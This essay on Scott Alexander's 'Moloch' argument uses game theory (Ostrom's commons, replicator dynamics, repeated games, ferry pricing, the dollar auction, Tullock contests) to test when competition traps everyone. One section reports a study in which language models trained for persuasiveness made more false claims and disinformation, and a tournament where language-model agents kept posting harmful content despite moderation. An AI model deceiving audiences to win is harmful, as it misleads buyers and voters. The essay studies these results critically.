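Some groups of users have kept a shared resource in good condition for centuries without private owners or a government in charge of it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

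In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, families own their fields but share the summer pastures. Under a rule from 1517, nobody may send up more cows than they can feed over the winter. Villagers can check this by counting cows, and nobody has to reveal how much grazing is worth to them. The official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine, which pays for at least part of the inspection.

Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best fishing spots. In the 1970s they drew up a list of named spots, far enough apart not to interfere with each other. Each September they drew lots for starting places, and then moved to the next spot each day, so everyone had turns at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisher arriving at a good spot on the assigned day would notice anyone already there. A rotation like this would benefit the nine users who crowd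 a resource with room for five.

Ostrom compared lasting institutions with failed ones, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tend to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where its limits are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
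- Punishments start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let them make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups within bigger ones.

Several of these match the theory. Clear boundaries keep out the newcomers who would ruin any pact on the lake. Monitors make it possible to punish the person who cheated instead of everyone, and small first punishments limit the damage from mistakes. But Ostrom's users also changed the rules of their own game, something most of the models leave out. They paid for monitors and punishments themselves instead of waiting for a court to make their agreements binding.

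Some fisheries have failed because they lacked one or more of these features. At Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, owners of large beach nets took turns at the water much as the fishers of Alanya did, but they had no effective way to keep out additional nets. As the number of nets grew, each got fewer turns, and the owners spent more and more on equipment without catching more fish. Around Bodrum in Turkey, different groups of fishers competed for the same waters and never agreed on common rules, and their fishery declined.

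Ostrom chose cases that were informative and well documented, so we can't infer from them how often users succeed. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and found the eight principles well supported. That is evidence about which groups last, but the features may be partly a result of success, since groups whose members trust each other may also find it easier to set up monitors and hold meetings. It is also unclear how far the findings extend to users who are strangers, live far apart or can easily leave.

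## Selection among competitors and the race to the bottom

Unlike Ostrom's villagers, rats on a crowded island can't recognise a trap and change the rules that caused it, and Jonah Wilberg thinks Alexander's essay is mainly about competitors in the rats' position. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (December 2025) points out that both of Alexander's summaries describe competitors who refuse a sacrifice and disappear as a result. This is selection, which doesn't require anyone to choose anything. Rats that make art lose ground to rats that only feed and breed, firms that pay a fair wage lose ground to firms that don't, and healthy cells lose ground to cancer cells. Wilberg claims this fits only the examples closest to the summaries, not all fourteen.

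If he is right, unselfishness is a weaker remedy than Nintil hoped. On Alexander's lake, an owner who cares enough about the other farms will install a filter, but will still earn $299 a month less than without one. If farms expand in proportion to their profits, such owners will run a shrinking share of the farms, because their concern for others does not make up the lost earnings. Wilberg draws the same conclusion in a later post.

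### The prisoner's dilemma in a population

Wilberg's model is a very large population in which each individual either always cooperates or always defects. They meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. (For firms, reproducing could mean opening new branches.)

Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so the average payoffs of the two types are

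f_C = xR + (1 − x)S and f_D = xT + (1 − x)P.

If the number of cooperators grows at the rate f_C and the number of defectors at the rate f_D, the whole population grows at the average rate, f = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. The share of cooperators changes according to the difference between their own growth and the average:

dx/dt = x(f_C − f) = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is more than R and P is more than S, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of x. The share of cooperators therefore falls towards zero from any mixed start. In the original card game, the difference in payoff is 1 + x. If 99% of the population start as cooperators, 69% still cooperate after two units of time, 13% after four and 2% after six. A population of only cooperators stays that way until a defector enters it.

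The average payoff of the whole population is

x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P.

In the card game this is 1 + 3x − x², which falls steadily from 3 to 1 as the cooperators disappear. Other prisoner's dilemmas behave differently:

| Share who cooperate | Card game (T = 5, S = 0) | Higher temptation (T = 7, S = 0) | Worse sucker's payoff (T = 5, S = −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
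| 90% | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.17 |
| 80% | 2.76 | 3.08 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a temptation payoff of 7, the first defectors gain more than their victims lose. As defection spreads, the average payoff rises until cooperators make up 83% of the population, and it drops below 3 only when they make up less than two-thirds. With a sucker's payoff of −8 instead, the average falls to about 0.1 and then recovers, because fewer cooperators remain to be exploited.

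The decline is steady only if T + S lies between 2P and 2R. The upper limit is the same condition that stops two players from doing better on average by cooperating only some of the time.

### Dying out and getting worse

The replicator equation uses only the difference between the two types' payoffs, so anything that changes both equally drops out. Suppose everyone in the card game gets a bonus of 3 whenever their partner defects, as in the earlier potential games example. Cooperators disappear exactly as fast as before, but as they do, the average payoff, now 4 − x², rises from 3 to 4.

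In both versions, as Alexander claims, those who take the opportunity prosper while the rest die out. The same is true when some farmers plant a better variety of wheat and others refuse. The claim that everyone ends up worse off is separate, and it depends on payoffs that have no effect on who wins.

"Die out" can also mislead, because the equation describes each type's share of the population, not its numbers. In the card game, cooperators grow at the rate 3x, which is never negative, so their number never falls if the population can expand without limit. They die out only if something limits the total population, so that one type's growth pushes out the other. Alexander's rats meet this condition because their island is full, but firms in a fast-growing market may not.

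### One fall or many

Wilberg thinks a population of pure defectors matches Alexander's final state well, in which human ingenuity can't make things any worse. But in Wilberg's model the average payoff falls once, from 3 to 1, and then stays there. In the game with a sucker's payoff of −8, some earlier states are worse than the final one.

A long series of falls requires new options. Braess's road is one such option, and it causes one fall. To see what a series would take, suppose families compete for houses near good schools by working longer hours. If a family has added k hours a week and the average family has added K, its payoff is

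10 − k + 2(k − K).

A family that works an hour more than the others loses 1 in free time and gains 2 from a better house. Once everyone has added the hour, nobody has a better house than before and everyone has lost 1. The same incentive then applies to the next hour, so payoffs go from 10 to 9, then 8, and so on. This is a genuine ratchet, and it rests on four assumptions:

- New ways to sacrifice something keep turning up.
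- Each gives the people who use it an advantage over those who don't.
- Once everybody uses it, they are all worse off than before.
- No other change that spreads makes up for the loss.

Selection explains only why options that meet the second condition spread. Whether they also meet the third depends on what people happen to invent. Farmers would adopt a filter purely out of self-interest if it also cut each farm's feed bill by $400, and the lake would get cleaner. If half of the options that spread left everyone worse off by 1 and the other half left everyone better off by 3, each person would gain an average of 1 per option.

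*Moloch Hasn't Won* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2019), a post that summarises Alexander's argument before attacking it, gives a reason to expect more bad options than good ones. Anything we value takes up resources, so strong competition for something else puts pressure on it even if nobody wants to destroy it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* replies that what is competitive and what is good for everyone may be partly connected, in which case the decline could stop before everything good is gone, but suspects that the connection weakens as the number of ways to compete grows.

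The rats illustrate both possibilities. Suppose a rat spends a fraction y of its time on music. If music does nothing for its breeding, its number of surviving young is proportional to 1 − y, and selection pushes y to zero. If music attracts mates, so that the number is proportional to (1 − y)(1 + 2y), rats that spend a quarter of their time on music have the most young, and selection stops there. But if the 2 in this formula were 1 or less, music would disappear even if it attracted some mates.

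*The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) comes closest to deriving a race to the bottom instead of assuming one. It models a population whose members play repeated two-player games, and lets both their strategies and their payoffs evolve. When only strategies evolve, cooperation quickly becomes common. When payoffs evolve too, both the cost and the benefit of cooperating rise, and defectors take over. The average payoff often falls, depending on one of the model's parameters.

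Larger benefits can destroy cooperation if the cost of cooperating also rises. If cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, the minimum discount factor δ needed for a trigger strategy to sustain cooperation is c/b. When the cost rises from 1 to 9 and the benefit from 3 to 12, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 instead of 2, but the threshold rises from 1/3 to 3/4. Players with a δ of 1/2 could therefore sustain cooperation before the change but not after it. This collapse can happen only once, though, because it leaves no cooperation to lose.

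However, letting payoffs evolve doesn't by itself produce a race to the bottom. *Coevolutionary games* (2009), a review, describes a study in which players could copy their neighbours' payoffs as well as their strategies. When the initial payoffs had the same order as in a social dilemma, the stag hunt prevailed. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* traces a route to a game in which cooperating is the dominant strategy.

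### Can competition create what people value?

In *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, a Post-AGI Workshop keynote published on LessWrong in January 2026, Beren Millidge considers a future in which many AI systems compete with each other. He asks whether fierce competition would remove everything except the drive to grow, as Alexander fears. Much of his evidence comes from biology.

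Plankton are enormously varied, even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is nearly the same everywhere. Millidge gives several reasons why a single best kind doesn't replace all the others. An organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, putting more energy into any one ability brings diminishing returns, and each species creates openings for others. When one species becomes very common, the others also gain more by specialising in countering it.

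This last effect can preserve cooperators too. If the sucker's payoff in the card game rises from 0 to 2, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is now the better reply to a defector. When a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2 + x on average and defectors earn 1 + 4x. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors only when they make up less than a third of the population, and the population settles at that share.

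Millidge claims, more boldly, that competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favoured affection, which helps people cooperate, and anger, which makes them punish cheats. He thinks Alexander gives too much credit to slack, meaning resources that competitors can use as they like, because slack mostly leads to random drift.

He expects cooperative values to evolve only if competitors have roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain any one of them. The competitors must also gain from dealing with each other, remember who cheated, and be able to communicate. They can't be clever enough to work out every time whether cheating would benefit them, because then they wouldn't need general rules such as "don't steal".

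Several readers objected that Millidge had shown less than he thought. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it currently benefits you, since people who cooperate for that reason will betray each other as soon as circumstances change. A third noted that humans have treated less powerful species badly. Millidge largely agreed. He replied that competition can produce good things but doesn't always, and that the cooperation it produces needn't include humans.

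Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that competition must destroy everything of value. It is weaker evidence about the future, because people judge the results of that competition by values it produced, and the losers might have judged the results differently.

### When cooperators win

Wilberg's model assumes that individuals meet at random, only once, and can't tell each other apart. He accepts that cooperation can survive if these assumptions change, and in February 2026 he published another post about three such changes: repeated meetings, networks and choice of partners.

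Start with repetition. Suppose that after each round of the card game, the same pair plays again with probability 0.9. Some individuals always defect. The others play tit-for-tat, which means that they cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever their partner did in the previous one. Their average total payoffs are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
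| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

This is a stag hunt, because repetition creates a second stable state without removing the one where everyone defects. Tit-for-tat earns more than defection if over 1/17 of the population (about 6%) plays it, and it then spreads to everyone. Below that share, it disappears. If the chance of another round is only 0.6, tit-for-tat needs half of the population to start with. If the chance is below 0.5, which is also the threshold for trigger strategies, defectors always win.

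Even a population of tit-for-tat players isn't completely secure. Individuals who cooperate unconditionally do equally well in it, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

Networks help by keeping cooperators together. Suppose each individual interacts only with k neighbours, and each cooperator pays a cost c for every neighbour to receive a benefit b. A well-known rule, which *Coevolution of public goods game and networks based on survival of the fittest* restates, is that natural selection favours cooperation if

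b/c > k.

If everyone has three neighbours and helping one of them lowers the helper's payoff by 1, the help must raise the neighbour's payoff by more than 3 for selection to favour cooperation. Cooperators in a cluster mostly help each other, and defectors can exploit only those at the edge.

The rule is an approximation with demanding assumptions. The population must be large, and the game must have only a small effect on how well individuals reproduce. The rule also depends on how individuals replace each other. It holds if a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. If successful individuals instead reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation in this game, because cooperators compete directly with the neighbours they have helped.

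Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derive versions of the replicator equation for several of these procedures on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, extend the analysis to networks whose connections differ in strength, as long as each individual's connections have the same total strength. An "effective" number of neighbours captures the influence of the network.

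The third change is assortment, which means that cooperators meet each other more often than chance would bring about. Suppose a fraction r of everyone's meetings are with their own type and the rest are random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The cooperator's advantage is

b[r + (1 − r)x] − c − b(1 − r)x = rb − c.

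The result doesn't depend on the share of cooperators, so they spread from any mixed start if rb > c and vanish if rb < c. Biologists call the condition rb > c Hamilton's rule. Hamilton used r for genetic relatedness, but a good reputation or the freedom to leave a bad partner can have the same effect. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* finds that letting members of a population change whom they deal with allows cooperators to win.

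### When everyone shares the benefit

A reader of Wilberg's February post objected that none of this helps if the benefits of cooperation are global. In Alexander's lake, for example, owners with filters can choose to deal only with each other, but their water is no cleaner than anyone else's and they still earn $300 less than competitors without filters. The reader argued that cooperation in such cases requires punishment, rewards or some other change in the payoffs.

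Wilberg conceded the point. He said he had focused on games between pairs because they seemed closer to Alexander's essay, but that networks still have an effect in larger groups, though a weaker one. He considered even a weak effect enough to rule out complete pessimism.

Research on public-goods games partly supports this reply, but mostly for benefits that stay local. *Coevolution of public goods game and networks* simulates individuals who die if they earn less than they need to survive, and whose replacements cooperate or defect at random. Cooperation thrives if the factor that multiplies contributions exceeds the average number of neighbours.

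This condition offers little hope when everyone is everyone else's neighbour. If a thousand people share the proceeds of a common fund equally, contributions must grow more than 999-fold to meet it. Each contributor would then get back at least 99.9% of their own contribution, so there would hardly be a dilemma. *Cooperators Unite!* likewise finds that when cooperators seek each other out, it helps particularly in medium-sized groups.

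Selection between groups can still favour a benefit that everyone within a group shares. *Moloch and multi-level selection* uses this idea to argue against Alexander. Suppose two lakes have a thousand farms each, with 900 filters on one lake and 100 on the other. Each profitable farm founds one new farm for every $100 of monthly profit and then closes. Farms that lose money close without founding any.

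| | Farms with filters | Profit of each | New farms | Farms without filters | Profit of each | New farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lake | 900 | $600 | 5,400 | 100 | $900 | 900 |
| Dirty lake | 100 | −$200 | 0 | 900 | $100 | 900 |

The share of farms with filters falls from 90% to 86% among the clean lake's successors and from 10% to zero among the dirty lake's. The overall share still rises from 50% to 75%, because far more of the new farms come from the clean lake.

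This process continues only if new lakes keep forming and keep differing from each other. Otherwise, polluters eventually take over within each lake. Cancer fits the same pattern. Cancer cells outgrow healthy cells within a body, but animals with better defences against cancer leave more young. A benefit that covers the whole planet is a harder case because there is no second planet to compete with ours.

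### How perfect is the competition?

Mowshowitz thinks people despair because they model the world as if competition were almost perfect. If it were, competitors would have to make any sacrifice that strengthened them, because somebody else would. He finds that most of the traps on Alexander's list haven't produced the predicted outcome. Most communities get most people to contribute, many employers pay more than the minimum wage, military budgets are mostly a reasonable share of the economy, and farmers never completely replaced foragers.

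In a follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, he accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except what people compete over. But he adds that "value remains" and concludes that competition must be imperfect. Economists define perfect competition by many conditions, including identical products, full information, and firms that can enter and leave a market freely. Even farmers' markets, a standard textbook example, don't meet them.

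Some markets are worse than perfectly competitive because firms can't easily leave. Mowshowitz mentions ride-sharing companies, which paid to enter in the hope of later profits, then found that too many others had done the same. Such markets may ruin the firms but suit customers who only want a cheap ride. Everyone loses only if the competition extends to all of life, so that nobody is merely a customer.

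The replicator equation can show how much these imperfections matter. If cooperators grow 1% a year more slowly than defectors, it takes about 920 years for their share to fall from 99% to 1%. Any change that favours cooperators during that time will delay or reverse this decline. New cooperators may also keep appearing. Suppose cooperators grow 5% more slowly per generation, but 2% of defectors in each generation become cooperators because of their upbringing. The population then settles at 40% cooperators.

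Mowshowitz also argues that extreme competition undermines itself. When nobody has anything to spare, people stop maintaining infrastructure and raising children, and the next shock brings the whole order down. This makes an endless decline less likely, though a cycle of decline and collapse would still be bad. He adds that the argument may not hold in a static world with very advanced technology, where shocks might stop, and he regards that as a different and serious problem.

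Wilberg replies that critics haven't refuted Alexander by pointing to the cooperation around us. Alexander compares the modern world to a whale carcass on the sea floor, which feeds everything around it until the food runs out. Critics would have to show that today's cooperation doesn't depend on a similarly temporary surplus. Wilberg asks whether the best examples of cooperation come from the modern period, which has been sustained by fossil fuels.

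Some good examples of cooperation are much older. Törbel's grazing rule dates from 1517, and if Millidge is right, people's cooperative instincts evolved when food was scarce. These cases don't show that cooperation would survive on a larger scale once the surplus is gone. But Wilberg's reply makes the prediction hard to test, since its defenders can call any good period temporary, however long it lasts.

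A return to scarcity isn't automatic either. Competition pushes wages down to subsistence only if the population grows whenever wages are above it, and for about two centuries richer societies have mostly had fewer children. Alexander could best respond by appealing to selection again. Groups that have many children regardless of income could eventually make up most of the population, but only if their descendants also have many children.

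### A force or a default?

Richard Ngo objects to treating Moloch as a cause. In his dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, one friend tells another about Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for everything we lack because our technology isn't good enough. The first friend blames Mot whenever someone dies of a disease that doctors can't yet cure. The other protests that no single force holds technology back, because lacking a technology is the normal state of affairs and escaping it takes work.

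Ngo thinks of coordination as a kind of technology. The limited liability company had to be invented, just as the steam engine did, and nobody needs a god to explain why people didn't have it earlier. A better arrangement can be easy to describe and still take years of negotiation, trust-building and revision. Ngo would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but drop it as "a reason why the world is one way, rather than another". One reader replied that failures of coordination are more fundamental than other gaps in technology, because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build.

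Wilberg answers that selection does supply a single force. The replicator equation describes how the share of cooperators changes over time, much as an equation in physics describes a pendulum's motion. If that share falls to zero under the equation, he sees no reason to deny that a force is at work.

The two views differ on what happens to cooperation after people achieve it. If cooperation is absent only by default, as the wheel once was, it should last once somebody works out how to establish it, but if a force opposes it, it should decay. In Wilberg's model, a population with 99% cooperators loses nearly all of them. In the repeated game with a 0.9 chance of another round, the same population loses its defectors, although cooperation could get started only if at least 6% played tit-for-tat. Ngo's account fits the repeated game better.

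The same replicator equation drives the share of cooperators up to 100% if R is more than T and S is more than P, so the equation itself can't be the force Wilberg is looking for. In his later posts, Wilberg uses payoffs like these to model an opposing force, and eventually treats both as possible outcomes of a single system. To explain the course of civilisation by selection against cooperators, he would need evidence that most important interactions have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and that people mostly meet at random, only once, and without knowing whom they are dealing with.

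## Whose losses count in the Pareto comparison

Competition that ruins the competitors can benefit other people. Suppose two companies run ferries to the same island. Each passenger costs $2 to carry, and if the lower fare is p dollars, 120 − 10p people travel each day. Passengers take the cheaper ferry, or split evenly if the fares are the same.

| Fare | Passengers | Profit of each company | Passengers' gain | Total |
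|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 50 | $125 | $125 | $375 |
| $5 | 70 | $105 | $245 | $455 |
| $2 | 100 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

The passengers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

If the companies can charge only $7 or $5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that drops to $5 alone carries all 70 passengers and earns $210, while the other earns nothing. Both therefore charge $5 and earn $105 each, instead of the $125 each would earn if both charged $7. If they can charge any fare, they keep undercutting each other until fares are close to $2 and profits are close to zero.

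A fare of $7 strictly Pareto-dominates a fare of $2 if we count only the two companies, but not if we also count the passengers, who would lose $375 a day. Payments between the companies and the passengers can't make the $7 fare better for everyone, because the $2 fare already gives the highest possible total, $500. But if the fare fell from $7 to $2 and the passengers paid each company $150 a day, everyone would be better off, with the passengers keeping $200.

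So the companies would see an agreement to charge $7 as cooperation, while everyone else would see it as a cartel. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) notes that US and EU competition law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. It also describes a case with no dilemma, in which an online platform and its sellers both gain at consumers' expense. They don't need an agreement because their interests already coincide.

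Studies of competition often count only one side's gains and losses. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates five firms, run by language models, that sell the same good for 365 days to consumers who buy from the cheapest firm they can see. It tests whether the firms can keep prices above cost, and reports how often they go bankrupt. Bankruptcy rates reasonably measure harm to the firms, but they leave out what buyers gain from low prices. In the ferry example, passengers gain from every fare cut, even below cost, as long as the ferries run. But if both companies go bankrupt and nobody replaces them, passengers lose the service, and everyone would have been better off with a $7 fare.

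The best way to fix the claim is to name the group it covers. The ferry companies are in a trap, but it is false that everyone on the route is. An alternative that is strictly better for everyone in a large group is also strictly better for everyone in any smaller group within it, so counting more people can remove a strict trap but never create one.

### The dollar auction

The second example on Alexander's list, the dollar auction, also depends on who counts. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. A player who has bid 95 cents against a rival's $1 would lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. The rival then has a similar reason to go higher. Martin Shubik, who published the game in 1971, wrote that payments totalling three to five dollars were not uncommon when he ran it at parties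 (Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

| Outcome | Winner | Second bidder | Auctioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single bid of 5 cents | +$0.95 | $0 | −$0.95 |
| Bidding stops at $2.05 and $2.00 | −$1.05 | −$2.00 | +$3.05 |

Both bidders would prefer the first outcome, but the auctioneer would lose $4. The money payoffs in each row add up to zero, so no outcome Pareto-dominates any other once the auctioneer is included.

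It is also unclear whether rational bidders would escalate. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, analyses two players with limited budgets who bid in steps of 5 cents and don't bid when they would gain nothing. If each has $2.50, the first player should open with 60 cents and the second should not bid.

We can find the 60 cents by working backwards. A bid of $2.50 wins, because nobody can top it. A player who has already bid $1.55 can reach $2.50 by adding 95 cents, which is worth doing to win a dollar. A player who has bid 60 cents can likewise reach $1.55 by adding 95 cents. A rival starting from zero would have to bid at least $1.55 to stop this, which is more than the prize is worth. O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap" but exploits some irrationality.

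Without budget limits, escalation can be rational. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, find an equilibrium in which whichever of two rivals is behind randomly chooses whether to bid again or drop out. With steps of 5 cents, the trailing bidder has to add 10 cents to take the lead, and does so with probability 0.9. The new leader then has a 10% chance of winning the dollar immediately, which is worth 10 cents. Otherwise the leader becomes the trailing bidder, whose expected gain from that point is zero. Taking the lead is therefore worth exactly the 10 cents it costs, so the trailing bidder does equally well by bidding or dropping out.

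Once the bids stand at 10 and 5 cents, total payments in this equilibrium reach $3 or more about one time in twenty. But Ødegaard and Zheng prove that no equilibrium raises more than a dollar on average, contrary to what Shubik expected. If totals of three to five dollars are common, equilibrium play can't fully explain them.

There is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which somebody bids 5 cents and nobody replies because anyone who did would expect a rivalry that uses up all the gains. A continuous range of other equilibria lies between the two extremes, and Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that observed escalation may be a coordination failure. Their later paper, *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (2022), shows that three bidders who keep overtaking each other can be better off than if only two of them stayed in, since a rivalry between two uses up almost all the gains.

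For the bidders, then, the some-equilibrium claim is true but the every-equilibrium claim is false. If we also count the auctioneer's money, both are false. People use the auction to model arms races, but the analogy with an auctioneer is weak there, because most of what two countries spend on missiles uses up labour and materials that could have made something else. Innovation contests are closer to the auction, because the sponsor can benefit from the losing entries as well as the winning one.

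### Language models that compete for an audience

In the ferry and auction examples, outsiders gain while the competitors lose. Competitors can also gain while outsiders lose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over audiences and found that the models often became less honest as they became more persuasive. The title refers to Alexander's essay.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and another language model chose between them while playing 20 different people. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the more popular message. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons the 20 people gave.

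Afterwards, the trained model competed with its untrained version on new items. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. The abstract pairs gains and harms from different training methods for sales, and from different models for elections, so it is better to compare figures for the same model and method. With text feedback, these were some of the results:

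| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

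Across all tasks, problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. In one case, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

Some of these effects are much better supported than others. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the rise comes entirely from the other run. By contrast, Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, with little variation between runs. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe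 behaviour fell slightly.

The gains in persuasiveness seem real. Llama's sales pitches won by 5.9 percentage points in simulation and had about the same advantage with human raters. But the experiment doesn't show that the sellers lose anything, so it doesn't show a Moloch trap for them. Two sellers divide a fixed audience, so one's gain is the other's loss. If both train their models in the same way, we should expect each to win half of the contests again.

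Suppose there are 1,000 buyers, each sale earns a seller $1, and training costs $20. Using the figure for Llama's sales pitches, the payoffs are:

| | B doesn't train | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't train | $500, $500 | $441, $539 |
| A trains | $539, $441 | $480, $480 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one for any training cost between zero and about $59. But the training cost and the fixed number of sales are both added assumptions. If better pitches attracted 50 more buyers, both sellers would earn $505 after training and neither would regret it. The buyers might still be worse off, but restraint would no longer be better for everybody.

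El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom "in which individual organizations gain at society's expense". If all the organisations gain, this is an ordinary case of harming outsiders rather than a trap in the Pareto sense, though it can be at least as serious. It becomes a trap if the outsiders lose more than the organisations gain and can pay them to stop.

If training costs nothing, both sellers end up where they started and only the buyers lose. Restraint is then better for the buyers and no worse for the sellers, so it weakly dominates. Counting outsiders therefore reveals an inefficiency that doesn't show up in the sellers' payoffs alone. This can't happen under strict dominance, because the sellers would also be better off.

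The training didn't require a rival, because both messages came from the same model. A monopolist that tuned its advertising to please an audience could make it just as misleading. Harmful content also doesn't always win. In a tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language-model agents competed for karma, a score for their posts. The two that chose the most harmful content finished last, and the three that chose the least took the top three places. Agents kept choosing harmful content even after moderators removed some of it. The ranking suggests they could have scored better with safer posts. If so, their behaviour was bad for them as well as others, but it wasn't an equilibrium.

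### When people care about their rank

A different problem arises when payoffs measure only how players compare with each other. Suppose each of two countries cares only about how many more missiles it has than the other. Building missiles is dominant, so both build 100. Each country's payoff is then 100 − 100 = 0, the same as if neither had built any, so neither has reason to regret the arms race.

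This is a constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Nobody can gain in such a game unless somebody else loses, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient. Alexander's second summary, in which relative positions stay the same while absolute positions get worse, therefore describes a trap only if people care about their absolute positions. If each missile lowers its builder's payoff by 0.1 because the country gives up other things it values, both countries end the race at −10 and are worse off than if neither had raced.

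A standard model of such races is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose ten players compete for a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If the others spend Y in total, a player who spends x can expect

100x/(x + Y) − x.

The player should increase x until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to the expected prize, which means that

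100Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

When all ten players spend the same amount, Y is 9x, and the solution is x = 9. Each player's one-in-ten chance of the prize is worth 10, which leaves an expected gain of 1 after subtracting the 9 spent on effort. If they made no effort and drew lots, each would expect 10.

| Players | Effort of each | Total effort | Payoff of each | Payoff with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
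| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The equilibrium is unique, so the claim about every equilibrium is true. But spending 9 isn't a dominant strategy. If the other nine agreed to spend 1 each, the best reply would be to spend 21, which gives an expected payoff of 49. If they spent 100 or more in total, the best reply would be to spend nothing.

Whether this is a trap for everyone again depends on where the effort goes. If ten companies bribe an official for a contract worth 100, together they lose 90 and the official gains 90. Counting the official, the total is still 100, and no outcome Pareto-dominates the equilibrium. (Corruption may be bad for other reasons, such as its effect on taxpayers.) If the companies spend the 90 on lobbyists who could have done something useful, nobody receives a matching gain. If they spend it on research, other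 people may gain more than the companies lose.

Most people probably care about both absolute and relative position. Suppose two neighbours each value their own income plus the amount by which it exceeds the average of their two incomes. If both earn 10, each has a payoff of 10. If their incomes rise to 11 and 15, the average is 13, so the first neighbour's payoff falls to 9. That neighbour has more money but is worse off by their own standards. Reversing the change would make both neighbours poorer but the first better off, so a change that leaves everybody poorer need not leave everybody worse off.

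It is therefore important to say which payoffs are being compared. When incomes are equal within each outcome, the relative part of the payoff cancels out, and showing that incomes have fallen is enough. When incomes are unequal, anyone who claims there is a trap must either give evidence of how much people care about rank or limit the claim to material losses.

### When the population changes

The Pareto test assumes that the same individuals exist in both outcomes, which isn't true in Alexander's story of the rats. An island with plenty of food fills up until the rats can barely survive. But most of the hungry rats would never have been born if earlier ones had bred less, so they can't be worse off than they would have been without the crowding.

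Suppose that the island will hold either 100 rats with a wellbeing of 10 each or 1,000 with a wellbeing of 2, where zero is a life just barely worth living. A few generations after the two histories diverge, no rat belongs to both. The Pareto comparison is then not false but undefined, and we need a further principle:

- By average wellbeing, the smaller population is better, with 10 against 2.
- By total wellbeing, the larger one is better, with 2,000 against 1,000.
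- If we count only those who exist in both cases, nobody does, so neither outcome is better.

People disagree deeply about these principles, and game theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The problem remains even if both histories contain the same number of individuals. If they are different individuals, nobody has a position in both histories to compare. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

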